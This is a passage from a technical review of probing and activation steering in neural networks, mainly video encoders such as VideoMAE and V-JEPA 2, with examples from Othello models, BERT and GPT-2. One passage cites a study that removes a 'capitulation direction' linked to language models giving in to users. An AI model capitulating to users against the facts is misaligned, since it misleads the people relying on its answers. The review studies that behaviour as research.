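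The results for the earlier layers also have a simple explanation. The residual stream carries a vector inserted after layer 0 forward to layer 5:

change at layer 5 = αv + changes in the updates of layers 1 to 5.

The first term alone raises the probe's score by α‖w‖. An early edit can therefore flip the classification even if no layer responds to it.

Directional purity would be 1.00 if the layers in between did not respond to the edit, but it is only 0.38 for an edit at layer 0. The part of the change perpendicular to v is then about 2.5 times as long as the part along v, so the layers respond strongly to the inserted vector. This isn't evidence that they use the vector as information about plausibility, because a random vector of the same length might cause an equally large perpendicular change.

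### Comparing the angles with chance

Alam also fitted a separate probe to each of the three IntPhys blocks at layer 5, with accuracies of 74.2 percent for object permanence (O1), 70.0 percent for O2 and 75.8 percent for O3. The angles between the three vectors were large, and Alam took this to mean that VideoMAE encodes the principles along separate directions. The plausibility and motion vectors were at a right angle, and Alam took that to mean that one can be steered without disturbing the other.

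In a space with many dimensions, however, unrelated vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions:

density ∝ (sin θ)^(d−2).

The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The angle therefore has a mean of 90° and a standard deviation of about 2.1° in 768 dimensions and about 7.2° in 64. The 64-dimensional figure applies when the states are reduced to 64 components, which confines a probe's vector to a 64-dimensional subspace. Alam's formula for the block angles ignores the sign of the cosine, so no angle exceeds 90°, and random pairs average 88.4° in 768 dimensions and 84.3° in 64.

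The last two columns of the next table give the share of random pairs whose angle would be at least as far from 90° as the reported angle.

| Pair of directions | Reported angle | Chance in 768 dimensions | Chance in 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 and O2 | 75.7° | practically zero | 5% |
| O1 and O3 | 76.3° | practically zero | 6% |
| O2 and O3 | 86.1° | 6% | 59% |
| Plausibility and a random vector | 85.0° | 2% | 49% |
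| Plausibility and motion direction | 90.0° | 100% | 100% |

The angle between O2 and O3 is typical of unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions. O1 overlaps with the other two somewhat more than chance would usually produce, but this is weak evidence because the probes probably don't spread their weights evenly over the 64 components. Uneven weights lower the effective number of dimensions, which makes larger overlaps more likely. Refitting the three probes many times with shuffled labels would show the range of overlaps to expect by chance.

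Noise is another reason for large angles. Each block provides only a third of the videos, so two probes for the same principle might point in quite different directions if they were fitted to different videos. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* fitted each probe five times on largely overlapping data, and the two least similar versions typically differed by 33° to 35°. To show that O2 and O3 have separate directions, Alam would need to find a larger angle between them than between two fits of O2.

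A random vector makes the same range of angles with any fixed vector, meaningful or not. The 85.0° between the plausibility vector and a random vector therefore can't support Alam's interpretation that the plausibility vector has a meaningful structure. A random vector drawn in all 768 dimensions would be at least this far from 90° about one time in sixty, so the result is a little unusual, but it isn't evidence about physics. Alam averages the 85.0° with the 90.0° for motion to get a "mean physics orthogonality" of 87.5°, so one of the two angles in that average comes from a comparison with a random vector.

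The angle to the motion direction is closer to 90° than expected by chance. The angle between two random vectors in 768 dimensions would round to 90.0° only about one time in fifty. This may be luck or a result of how Alam computed the motion vector, and repeating the measurement with other clips would help to tell which. Alam also compares the angle with the 69° to 83° that Joseph and colleagues reported, but those were average angles between subspaces with many dimensions and are not comparable with an angle between two vectors.

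### How many directions does plausibility need?

Alam also argued for steering with a single vector by removing probe directions one at a time, as Joseph and colleagues had done. Accuracy fell to near chance within two or three rounds, and Alam concluded that two or three directions contain most of the information about plausibility. Joseph and colleagues had counted 15 directions in V-JEPA 2, but their probe started from a higher accuracy and so had further to fall.

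Such a count also depends on whether each round removes a filter or a pattern. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that another linear probe can still recover the concept after a filter is removed, but not after the pattern is removed. In the two-coordinate example, the classes differ only along (1, 0). If a researcher removes the probe direction (1, −0.8), a new probe still classifies 59 percent of clips correctly. Removing (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, in which the two classes have the same mean. A concept that varies along one direction can thus take several rounds of probe removal, so an experimenter can't use the number of rounds to decide how many directions to steer along.

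### A readout that could settle the claim

Alam's results suggest that a linear probe may be able to read plausibility from the base-size VideoMAE to some extent, though the accuracy needs checking with grouped folds. Vectors added at early layers reach layer 5, and the layers in between respond to them. But all the steering measurements come from the probe at layer 5, so they can't show that steering changes what VideoMAE predicts.

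A separately fitted probe at a later layer would be a better readout, but it could still pick up the added vector carried forward by the residual stream. VideoMAE's own pixel predictions would avoid this problem. Alam suggests connecting the decoder as a next step, to make the effect of an edit visible.

The matched IntPhys films would make this a sharp test. An experimenter could give the model the opening of a film, hide the ending, add αv in the encoder and let the decoder predict what comes next. Each opening has a possible and an impossible ending in its set of four, so the experimenter can compare the prediction with both:

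D(α) = error against the impossible ending − error against the possible ending.

If the edit makes the model predict impossible events, D should fall as α increases and rise as α decreases. Averaging D over the two openings of a set rules out the possibility that the edit merely makes the model predict more objects. A final scene with two objects is impossible after an opening with one object but possible after an opening with two, so such an edit would lower D for one opening and raise it for the other, leaving the average about the same. A random vector of the same length and the difference of means would be natural comparisons.

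The result might still be hard to interpret. Alam describes the edit as shifting the model's physical expectations, which D measures. But the probe was trained on complete films, in which the violation had already happened, so its direction may represent "something impossible has happened" without affecting those expectations. D could then stay the same even if later layers use the direction.

VideoMAE may also be the wrong model for the test. During training it received some patches from every part of the clip, so it was not trained to predict an entire ending. Its successor, VideoMAE-v2, did poorly on the surprise test of Garrido and colleagues. An edit can't change the decoder's prediction of how the clip ends if the decoder makes no such prediction without the edit.

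V-JEPA, which did well on that test, is a better candidate. The experimenter would fit a plausibility probe to V-JEPA's encoder and edit only the encoder that processes the opening. If the second encoder, which computes the representations of the real ending, were edited too, the target would move along with the prediction, and the error could change even though the model still predicted the same ending.

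## How to test whether the model uses what was written

Comparing a model's own predictions before and after an edit has a well-known precedent in work on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games. The network received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time.

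They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong, compared with at least 27 percent on an untrained transformer. Using a small neural network as the probe cut the error to 1.7 percent. To test whether the transformer used this information, they chose one square and shifted the hidden states until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They then compared the transformer's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal predictions and missed legal moves. Without the edit, the transformer made 2.68 such errors per position, because it was still predicting moves for the old board. The edit reduced this to 0.12, and worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach.

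A nonlinear probe does not supply a direction to steer along. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found one by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the colours. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two. Adding the new probe directions to the residual stream reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, so simple steering worked as well as the earlier method.

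This is strong evidence because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should become legal after the edit, and an edit that merely disturbed the network would be very unlikely to produce that set.

### What to measure after the edit

The weakest test is to apply the probe that supplied the direction where the experimenter made the edit. The probe's score rose in Alam's experiment, but it has to rise whether or not the network uses the direction.

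A separate probe fitted to other clips, which Joseph and colleagues used for motion direction, can show that the edit does not just exploit the quirks of one fitted probe. But some of the same arithmetic remains. If this probe has weights u and reads the layer where the experimenter added αv, its score changes by

α(u·v) = α‖u‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between u and v. Two good probes for the same variable often point in similar directions, in which case both scores rise together. Agreement between them shows that the direction holds up on new clips. It says nothing about what the later layers do.

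A probe at a later layer can show whether the edit survives. In an example from Li and colleagues, the probe at the fifth layer detected the new disc after the edit, but the probe at the next layer detected the old one again. The network had probably restored the old disc from the hidden states of earlier moves, which the researchers had not edited. The new disc persisted only after they repeated the edit at later layers.

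The residual stream carries the added vector αv forward, so the experimenter should subtract αv from the later hidden state before probing it. Any remaining change then comes from the layers in between. Even if a change remains, the variable may no longer influence the output, as Wang and colleagues found for motion in their generator.

The model's own output is therefore a better readout. A tracking program can measure an object's speed or direction in a generated video. Kneifl and colleagues changed the direction of a rolling ball by steering. A measured change in the video shows that the edit affects the model's behaviour, but only further comparisons can show that the edit changed the intended variable and not something else.

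### Controls for a steering experiment

A push in any direction may change a video, so the experimenter also needs to try pushes of the same length in random directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)* compared each probe direction in a robot-control model with three random ones. A meaningless direction would have a larger effect than all three one time in four. With 19 random directions, this would happen one time in twenty.

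Even so, a probe direction can fairly easily have more effect than a random one. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how much small steps in different directions changed the outputs of four language models. Most of the sensitivity lay in a median of 23 to 47 directions, about one percent of the dimensions, and a random vector mostly misses these. Probe directions changed the output 38 percent more than random ones, whether or not the change favoured the concept. A stricter comparison would use probes fitted to shuffled labels or to an unrelated variable such as the ball's colour, since these also follow the ways hidden states normally vary.

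Reversing the direction tests whether an edit is merely damaging the video. If adding v speeds a ball up, subtracting it should slow the ball down. An edit that slows the ball with either sign is probably just degrading the video. Random directions can also pass this test, because the change in the output is roughly proportional to α when α is small enough.

An edit with α = 0 should leave the output unchanged, and larger values of α should have larger effects. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models (2026)* reports that its edits met both conditions and reached the output, but none of seven ways of choosing the direction moved the output as intended. A graded response therefore shows that an edit affects the output, but not that it writes the intended variable.

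For a quantity such as speed, a stricter test is whether the output changes by the right amount. An edit of size α along v raises the probe's reading by α‖w‖, so α = 1/‖w‖ raises it by one metre per second. If the model uses the direction as the probe does, the generated ball should speed up by about that much. A much smaller or larger change would mean that the edit influences speed without setting it to the chosen value.

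The experimenter should also measure variables that ought to stay the same, such as the ball's size and colour, the background and the motion of other objects. *The Information Geometry of Softmax (2026)* warns that adding a probe's weights directly to a language model's hidden states can shift unrelated concepts, and proposes an edit that keeps these shifts small. When comparing several directions, the experimenter can set the strength of each so that they all disturb the background equally. Sadeghi and Becker matched strengths in a similar way using unrelated text, but they caution that directions that disturb unrelated text equally may not disturb the task equally.

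Finally, the edited states should stay within the range that real clips produce. The simplest check is to compare v·h after the edit with its values across unedited clips. But this can miss an abnormal state, because each coordinate may have an ordinary value even though the combination never occurs in a real clip.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering tests sufficiency, meaning that a change along v is enough to change the output. To test necessity, the experimenter removes the direction,

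h → h − (v·h)v,

and checks whether the model gets worse at something that should depend on the variable. The two tests can disagree. If a network stores a ball's speed in two places, changing one copy may alter the video, while removing it does no harm because the other copy takes over.

In the second half of an Othello game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer of the network than the complete board, so the network may have a shortcut that does not need every square. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, leaving an average of only 0.11 errors. An edit can therefore change the moves even if the network does not need the whole representation to find them.

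In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property's probe directions from BERT round by round, as Joseph and colleagues did later, until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still did its original task, predicting the words of a sentence. Before any removal, it got about 94 percent of them right. The last two columns of the table give its accuracy after removing the property's directions and after removing an equal number of random ones.

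| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
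| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can accurately decode phrase boundaries from BERT's hidden states, but removing that information doesn't hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part of speech hurts them far more than removing random directions does, which shows that BERT uses it. Removing grammatical relations also hurts the predictions, but this is little evidence that BERT uses them. It means removing 738 of the hidden states' 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 would ruin the predictions.

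Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between probe accuracy and the loss from removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a model does not always use what a probe can read.

Their result applies to one layer and one task. BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The words in this experiment were also visible in the input, so BERT mainly had to repeat them. When the target words were hidden, as in training, the boundaries looked slightly useful. Removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent.

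### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can have exactly the intended effect while working through a path the network never normally uses. In their example, a tiny network copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The number x reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ is connected but dormant, because it is 0 for every input.

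Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h₃ altogether. It reads the input perfectly, since v·h = x/√2. To write with it, the experimenter copies the value along v from a run on another input x′:

h → h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

For x = 1 and x′ = 5, this adds (2, 2, 0).

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, edited along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

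The output is 5, as if the input had been 5, but h₃ still holds 1. The edit passes the difference between the two inputs from h₁ to h₂, which sends it on to the output.

Most of the controls above would miss this. Adding αv changes the output in proportion to α, and reversing the sign of α reverses the change. The edited value along v also occurs in real runs. The necessity test misses the problem too, because removing v from the hidden state gives an output of 0 for every input. The problem is visible only in h₂, which is 2 after the edit but 0 in every real run.

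A ridge probe fitted to this network would give h₂ no weight, because h₂ never varies. The danger is greater for directions that researchers train to change the output as much as possible. Makelov and colleagues trained one in GPT-2, a language model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. GPT-2 normally predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Swapping the values along the trained direction between sentences that mention the names in a different order reduced GPT-2's preference for "Mary" by 46.7 percent.

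The direction lay in the part of one layer that processes each token separately. Swapping all the hidden values in that part strengthened the preference by 8 percent instead of reducing it. When the researchers removed the component of the direction that could not affect the output, the direction's effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. The same operation on a direction in the residual stream, where most video steering takes place, reduced the effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. The researchers consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

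### The reply, and a reference for the size of an effect

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this test also rejects h₃, the unit that really carries the number. Raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction also has no effect. Removing that part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying the value along this remaining direction from input 5 to input 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

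The number 1.8 arises because the copying formula assumes a vector of length one, and the remainder is shorter. Rescaling the remainder to length one changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so h₃ passes. Rescaling removes the loss here, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because its remainder points the same way as h₃'s. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6 and looks better than h₃. Either way, the test can't identify the misleading direction in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader objection.

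They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, where the trained direction weakened the preference for "Mary" but changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases. They regard this as a failure to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the answer, so one part can matter without reversing it alone. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The reply rightly objects that such a direction may work for no other facts, so a learned steering direction, like a probe, needs to be tested on held-out examples.

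In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) judge effects like these without deciding what counts as an illusion. They copy the complete hidden state from one run to the same place in another and use the resulting change in output as a reference. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of copying all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, the rest would have to move it back by about 55 percentage points.

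In their experiments, directions trained to favour the desired answer often had a larger effect than the complete copy, which served as the reference. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match the effect of the complete copy instead. The excess therefore came largely from the training method, so a larger effect was not better evidence that the direction carried the variable. For video, a similar reference would be the effect of copying all the hidden states at one layer from a clip of a fast ball to one of a slow ball. Steering can exceed that reference just because the experimenter chose a large α.

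### Does a better probe steer better?

When different directions are fitted to the same concept, their accuracy as probes can be a poor guide to how well they steer the model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. Linear probes and differences of means detected the concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 0.940 and 0.942. For steering, another language model rated the generated text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The difference of means scored 0.239 overall and the probe only 0.098, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

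The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very low rating pulls it down sharply. This matters because, with every method, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions. In earlier layers, steering past a certain strength also made the concept less present. The benchmark therefore measures whether steering gives usable control, not just whether a direction has some effect.

Probe accuracy may be more informative when comparing models. In three language models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing (2026)* removed a direction linked to giving in to the user. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 did not change the models' behaviour, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the direction with the lowest score had clearly beaten its shuffled-label control,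 so a better-than-chance score did not guarantee that removing the direction would change behaviour. Three models are too few to establish a threshold.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also be the wrong place to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best (2026)* found that steering in multimodal models generally worked best at earlier layers than the one where the probe was most accurate, though in one model steering peaked late. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed (2026)* found that steering towards facts worked only in late layers of one Gemma model. In the middle layer, a nonlinear probe could read the facts, but their directions did not line up with the weights that produce the output. A score for this alignment predicted steering strength, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Experimenters therefore have to test steering at several layers, not just the one with the most accurate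 probe.

For individual cases, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering (2026)* found no relation at all in a medical language model. The correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002. Shafran and Geva suggest why the effect can vary so much from one input to the next. For small steps, they write it as a product:

effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

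Capacity is how strongly the output changes with a step along v. Responsiveness is low when the words that express the concept have almost no probability, or almost all of it. Alignment is how well the change in output matches those words. When it is negative, steering suppresses the concept. All three depend on the input, and a probe's accuracy doesn't measure any of them.

An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker fits the idea of responsiveness. They steered three language models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

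Shafran and Geva also used capacity to find better steering directions. They restricted linear probes to directions the output was sensitive to, which improved median steering performance by 17 to 118 percent and lowered detection accuracy by only 3 percent. To apply this to a video generator, we would need to calculate how small changes in the hidden states affect a measurement such as the ball's speed, through all the remaining layers and denoising steps.

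## Why motion direction resists a single steering vector

A steering vector can push a hidden state towards higher or lower speed, or towards or away from "impossible". But a ball's heading (its direction of motion) has no high or low end, because 0° comes right after 359°. When Joseph and colleagues tried to change the heading that a probe reads from V-JEPA 2, editing along one probe had almost no effect, while editing along dozens of directions in the hidden states together worked. Heading is hard to steer partly because it is circular and partly because of how many of these directions vary with it, a number that is surprisingly hard to determine.

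### Headings on a ring

Joseph and colleagues examined single units in the small networks that process each token separately. They modelled each unit's activation y as

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ,

where θ is the ball's heading. The unit is most active at the angle atan2(β₂, β₁), its preferred direction. At layer 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, in the Physics Emergence Zone, most units respond strongly to heading, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. At layer 0 the tuning is sporadic. The researchers call the arrangement a circular population code, after a similar one in the visual cortex, and found no counterpart for speed.

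In such a code, the average hidden states for different headings form a ring. Suppose heading θ sits at the point (cos θ, sin θ) and an experimenter wants every ball to head towards 90°. The obvious edit is to add (0, α) to every state. The table shows the resulting angle and, in brackets, the distance from the centre, which is 1 in unedited clips.

| Heading before the edit | After adding (0, 1) | After adding (0, 5) |
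|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45° (1.4) | 79° (5.1) |
| 90° | 90° (2.0) | 90° (6.0) |
| 180° | 135° (1.4) | 101° (5.1) |
| 270° | none (0) | 90° (4.0) |

The weak push turns some balls halfway and erases the heading of the ball that was moving the opposite way. The strong push brings every angle within 12° of the target, but it does so by moving the states four to six times as far from the centre as those of any real clip.

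No other fixed vector can do the job exactly. Adding the same vector to every state slides the whole ring without changing its shape, so two headings at different points before the edit are still at different points afterwards. To turn θ into a target θ*, the edit has to add

(cos θ* − cos θ, sin θ* − sin θ),

which depends on where the ball was heading in the first place.

### Counting directions by removing them

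To count the directions that carry a variable, Joseph and colleagues fitted and removed one probe after another, a method they adapted from *Null It Out* (2020), which had used it to hide an attribute such as gender from linear classifiers. A heading probe has two weight vectors, one for the sine and one for the cosine, and each round removes both from the matrix of hidden states X:

X → X − XQQᵀ,

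where the columns of Q are two perpendicular unit vectors that span the weights. K rounds therefore count as 2K dimensions. The rounds stop when R² on the test clips falls below 0.1 or the average error exceeds 80°. A plausibility probe has one output, so it removes one direction per round, and the rounds stop once its accuracy falls below 55 percent.

By this method, plausibility takes up about 20 dimensions in the Physics Emergence Zone and heading takes up 40 to 50, rising to as many as 80 near the output. These figures don't match the sizes of the subspaces the same paper compares, where heading has 136 dimensions at layer 8 alone. Different stopping rules may explain some of the gap, because the paper also mentions a threshold of 0.3 for heading, which would end the rounds sooner. The larger figures for heading also change sharply between adjacent layers, from 14 dimensions at layer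 2 to 114 at layer 3, and from 122 at layer 9 to 66 at layer 10 and 120 at layer 11. An encoder is unlikely to reorganise itself that often, so much of this variation probably comes from the procedure.

The score for heading falls and rises in a sawtooth over the rounds, unlike the score for speed. Joseph and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the encoder stores heading in pairs of features, one following the sine and the other the cosine. A probe needs both, since 60° and 300°, for example, have the same cosine. If a round removes one member of a pair, the score drops until later rounds reach a complete pair.

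This explanation is plausible but incomplete. As described, each round removes the sine and cosine weights together, which should take out a pair at once. An exact least-squares fit to the training clips also cannot improve when dimensions are removed. The upward strokes must therefore involve something else, such as probes that stopped training before reaching the best fit, or differences between the training and test clips.

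### What the steering test measured

Joseph and colleagues steered by editing each hidden state only within the subspace spanned by the fitted probes, rather than by adding a fixed vector. They set the coordinates in that subspace so that all the probes would predict the target heading. The change therefore differs from clip to clip, as it must when headings are arranged in a ring.

Steering with one probe at layer 8 left the average error to the target direction above 80°, while using all the probes reduced it to below 0.5°. The second result is weaker evidence that the steering worked if the same probes were used to define the edit and measure the error, because the edit is calculated to make those probes output the target direction.

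A second experiment used separate probes for steering and evaluation. The researchers fitted 25 steering probes to 240 clips and trained an evaluation probe on 103 others. They then edited the hidden states of those 103 clips, with a target direction of 90° for every clip. Before the edit, the evaluation probe's readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Using one to five steering probes left the error above 50°, while using 20 probes, or 40 directions, reduced it to 11.9°. As the readings approached the target, they moved away from the balls' true headings.

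The evaluation probe's R² of 0.99 is weak evidence of its accuracy, because it was measured on the same 103 clips the probe was trained on. The test is useful because the steering probes came from different clips. Their directions evidently encode heading in new clips too.

However, the readout was a linear probe at layer 8, the same layer the researchers edited. They did not run the edited states through the remaining layers or V-JEPA 2's predictor, so the experiment did not measure the model's behaviour. This also weakens a comparison in Joseph and colleagues' abstract, which says that steering heading takes orders of magnitude more dimensions than steering concepts in language models. Steering a language model usually counts as successful when the text changes, which only requires an edit to reach the directions that later layers use. An edit that changes a separate probe's reading has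 to reach the directions the probe uses, and there may be far more of these.

### Dimension or redundancy?

A heading is fully described by two numbers, its sine and its cosine. A count of 40 or 136 therefore cannot be the dimension of the variable itself. Nor does a population code need many dimensions. A unit with preferred direction φ and the tuning described above responds in proportion to

cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ,

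so thousands of such units still vary with heading in a single plane.

The extra dimensions may come from redundancy. For example, a layer could hold ten equally good copies of the heading, each with different noise, and the evaluation probe could average them. For a ball heading towards 0°, resetting one copy to 90° would move the probe's reading to only 6°. Resetting five would move it to 45°, and resetting eight to 76°. The gradual improvement in the steering test is consistent with redundancy but doesn't prove it.

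*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) responds directly to the counting method and shows that the count can grow without any additional copies of the signal. Its example uses a signal s and an unrelated quantity n of equal variance. If one coordinate holds s and another holds n, one round of erasure removes the signal. If the coordinates instead hold s + n and n, the information is the same, and the best probe recovers s with weights along (1, −1). Removing this direction leaves only the sum of the two coordinates, s + 2n, from which a new probe can still predict s with an R² of 0.2. The method therefore needs a second round and counts two dimensions instead of one.

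They then repeated the test with an angle, using its sine, its cosine and two unrelated numbers as coordinates. They used the probe settings and stopping rule that Joseph and colleagues had published. With 4,000 examples and unmixed coordinates, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. When the coordinates were mixed, it ran for an average of 5.75 rounds, even with a cap of eight. At two dimensions per round, that is 11.5 dimensions in a space that has only four. The rounds don't always remove new directions, so counting two dimensions for each can overstate how much of the space they have covered.

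One could object that a network's own coordinates are not arbitrary, since experimenters measure the size of every edit in them. Jin and colleagues accept that researchers may study the geometry in these coordinates if they state that they are doing so, and they consider the held-out steering result valid evidence about V-JEPA 2. But they object to treating the number of rounds as the dimension of a concept.

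Other ways of counting give very different answers. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports that heading occupies 57 percent of the dimensions, or roughly 580, in a V-JEPA 2 of the same size. Yet removing two directions is always enough to hide heading from linear probes on a given set of clips. The first direction consists of each coordinate's covariance with cos θ, and the second of its covariance with sin θ. After both are removed, no coordinate has any linear relation to heading in those clips, so the best linear probe can only predict the mean.

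Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested the equivalent for a binary label on word vectors. Removing the difference between the average masculine and the average feminine word hid gender from linear classifiers in one step, while the iterative method needed 10 to 15. However, one-step removal requires accurate averages. Jin and colleagues simulated data with 1,024 coordinates and a label that depended on only one of them. New probes still reached an AUC of 0.88 when the difference of means that was removed had been estimated from 100 examples, and 0.57 when it had been estimated from 8,000. Removal based on a few hundred ball clips could therefore leave heading quite readable in new clips.

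Averages also suggest a much smaller steering edit. If μ(θ) is the average hidden state of clips with heading θ, an experimenter could add

μ(θ*) − μ(θ)

to each clip with that heading. This changes all the copies at once. Any linear probe that is right on average for both headings will then give the target on average, after an edit with a single vector per starting heading. Joseph and colleagues needed dozens of directions at least partly because they steered along probe weights, which can differ greatly from the way the hidden states change between headings. They also tried editing the ring of tuned units alone, without much effect. That may be because the residual stream still carried the heading from earlier layers.

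The same problems affect the contrast with plausibility in VideoMAE, for which Alam counted two or three directions. VideoMAE is a different, smaller model, and that count used fewer videos and a less accurate first probe. Even within V-JEPA 2, the count for plausibility is 1 in each of the first five layers, where a probe can hardly read plausibility, and varies between 6 and 32 in the last four. A low count may therefore mean only that the first probe was weak.

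### Steering along a curve

An experimenter may also want to change a ball's heading gradually, passing through all the headings in between. A straight line between 0° and 180° on the ring passes through the centre, where there is no heading. Manifold steering instead follows the curve on which the model's hidden states normally lie.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this mainly on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its hidden states over questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages lie on a ring in the order of the week. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them, using a cubic spline. They then replaced the model's hidden state with each of 50 points between two days, either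 along the curve or a straight line, and recorded the probability the model gave to each day.

Along the curve, the probability moved from one day to the next in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The answers also stayed closer to the range of probabilities the model produces without any edit when they followed the curve. For weekdays the distance from that range was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. A search for hidden states that would produce a natural sequence of answers found states that lay closer to the curve than to the line.

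This test measures the model's own output, which the test on V-JEPA 2 did not. However, both paths begin and end at the same averages, so the curve can only do better at the points in between. To give every ball the same heading, jumping directly to that heading's average should work just as well. Replacing the whole state with an average could also erase information about the ball's colour and position, so a video experiment would need to edit only the part of the state that varies with heading.

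Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which a car must gain momentum to escape a valley. They moved the image encoder's hidden state from one car position to another in 20 steps. On the straight path, the predicted frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. On the curved path, the car moved smoothly up the hill. These frames are direct evidence that the edit changes the output. The reported position probabilities are weaker evidence, because the researchers calculated them from the distance between the edited state and the average state for each position. A path fitted through those averages is bound to score well on that measure.

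How much steering along a curve helps depends on how strongly the hidden states bend. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial surfaces and found that straight steering broke down above a certain curvature because it pushed points off the surface. Stronger steering made this worse. Fitting the curve normally requires labels, such as the day or the heading, but *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface from unlabeled hidden states.

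For large video encoders, the closest experiment concerns camera motion. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues found that probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 decoded camera motion best at 60 to 70 percent of the depth, with an AUC above 0.90. The hidden states of a single video follow a smooth path over time, so they steered along splines to interpolate between camera motions. The results were smoother and progressed more coherently than with straight interpolation. But a spline is smooth by design, so smoothness alone doesn't show that the encoder's later predictions would follow the new camera motion. Their probes for intuitive physics stayed near chance in both models, which conflicts with the results of Joseph and colleagues, perhaps because the videos or probes differed.

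### Single vectors in a model of fluids

Steering with a single vector has had visible effects in Walrus, a transformer that predicts the next state of a physical simulation from the previous ones. Its training data include flowing liquids, exploding stars and chemical reactions. Fear, Bietti and colleagues (*Physics Steering*, 2025) averaged its hidden states separately over simulations of flows with vortices and of smooth flows, and took the difference between the two averages. They added this difference to the output of the last layer before the decoder, then rescaled the sum to the length of the original output.

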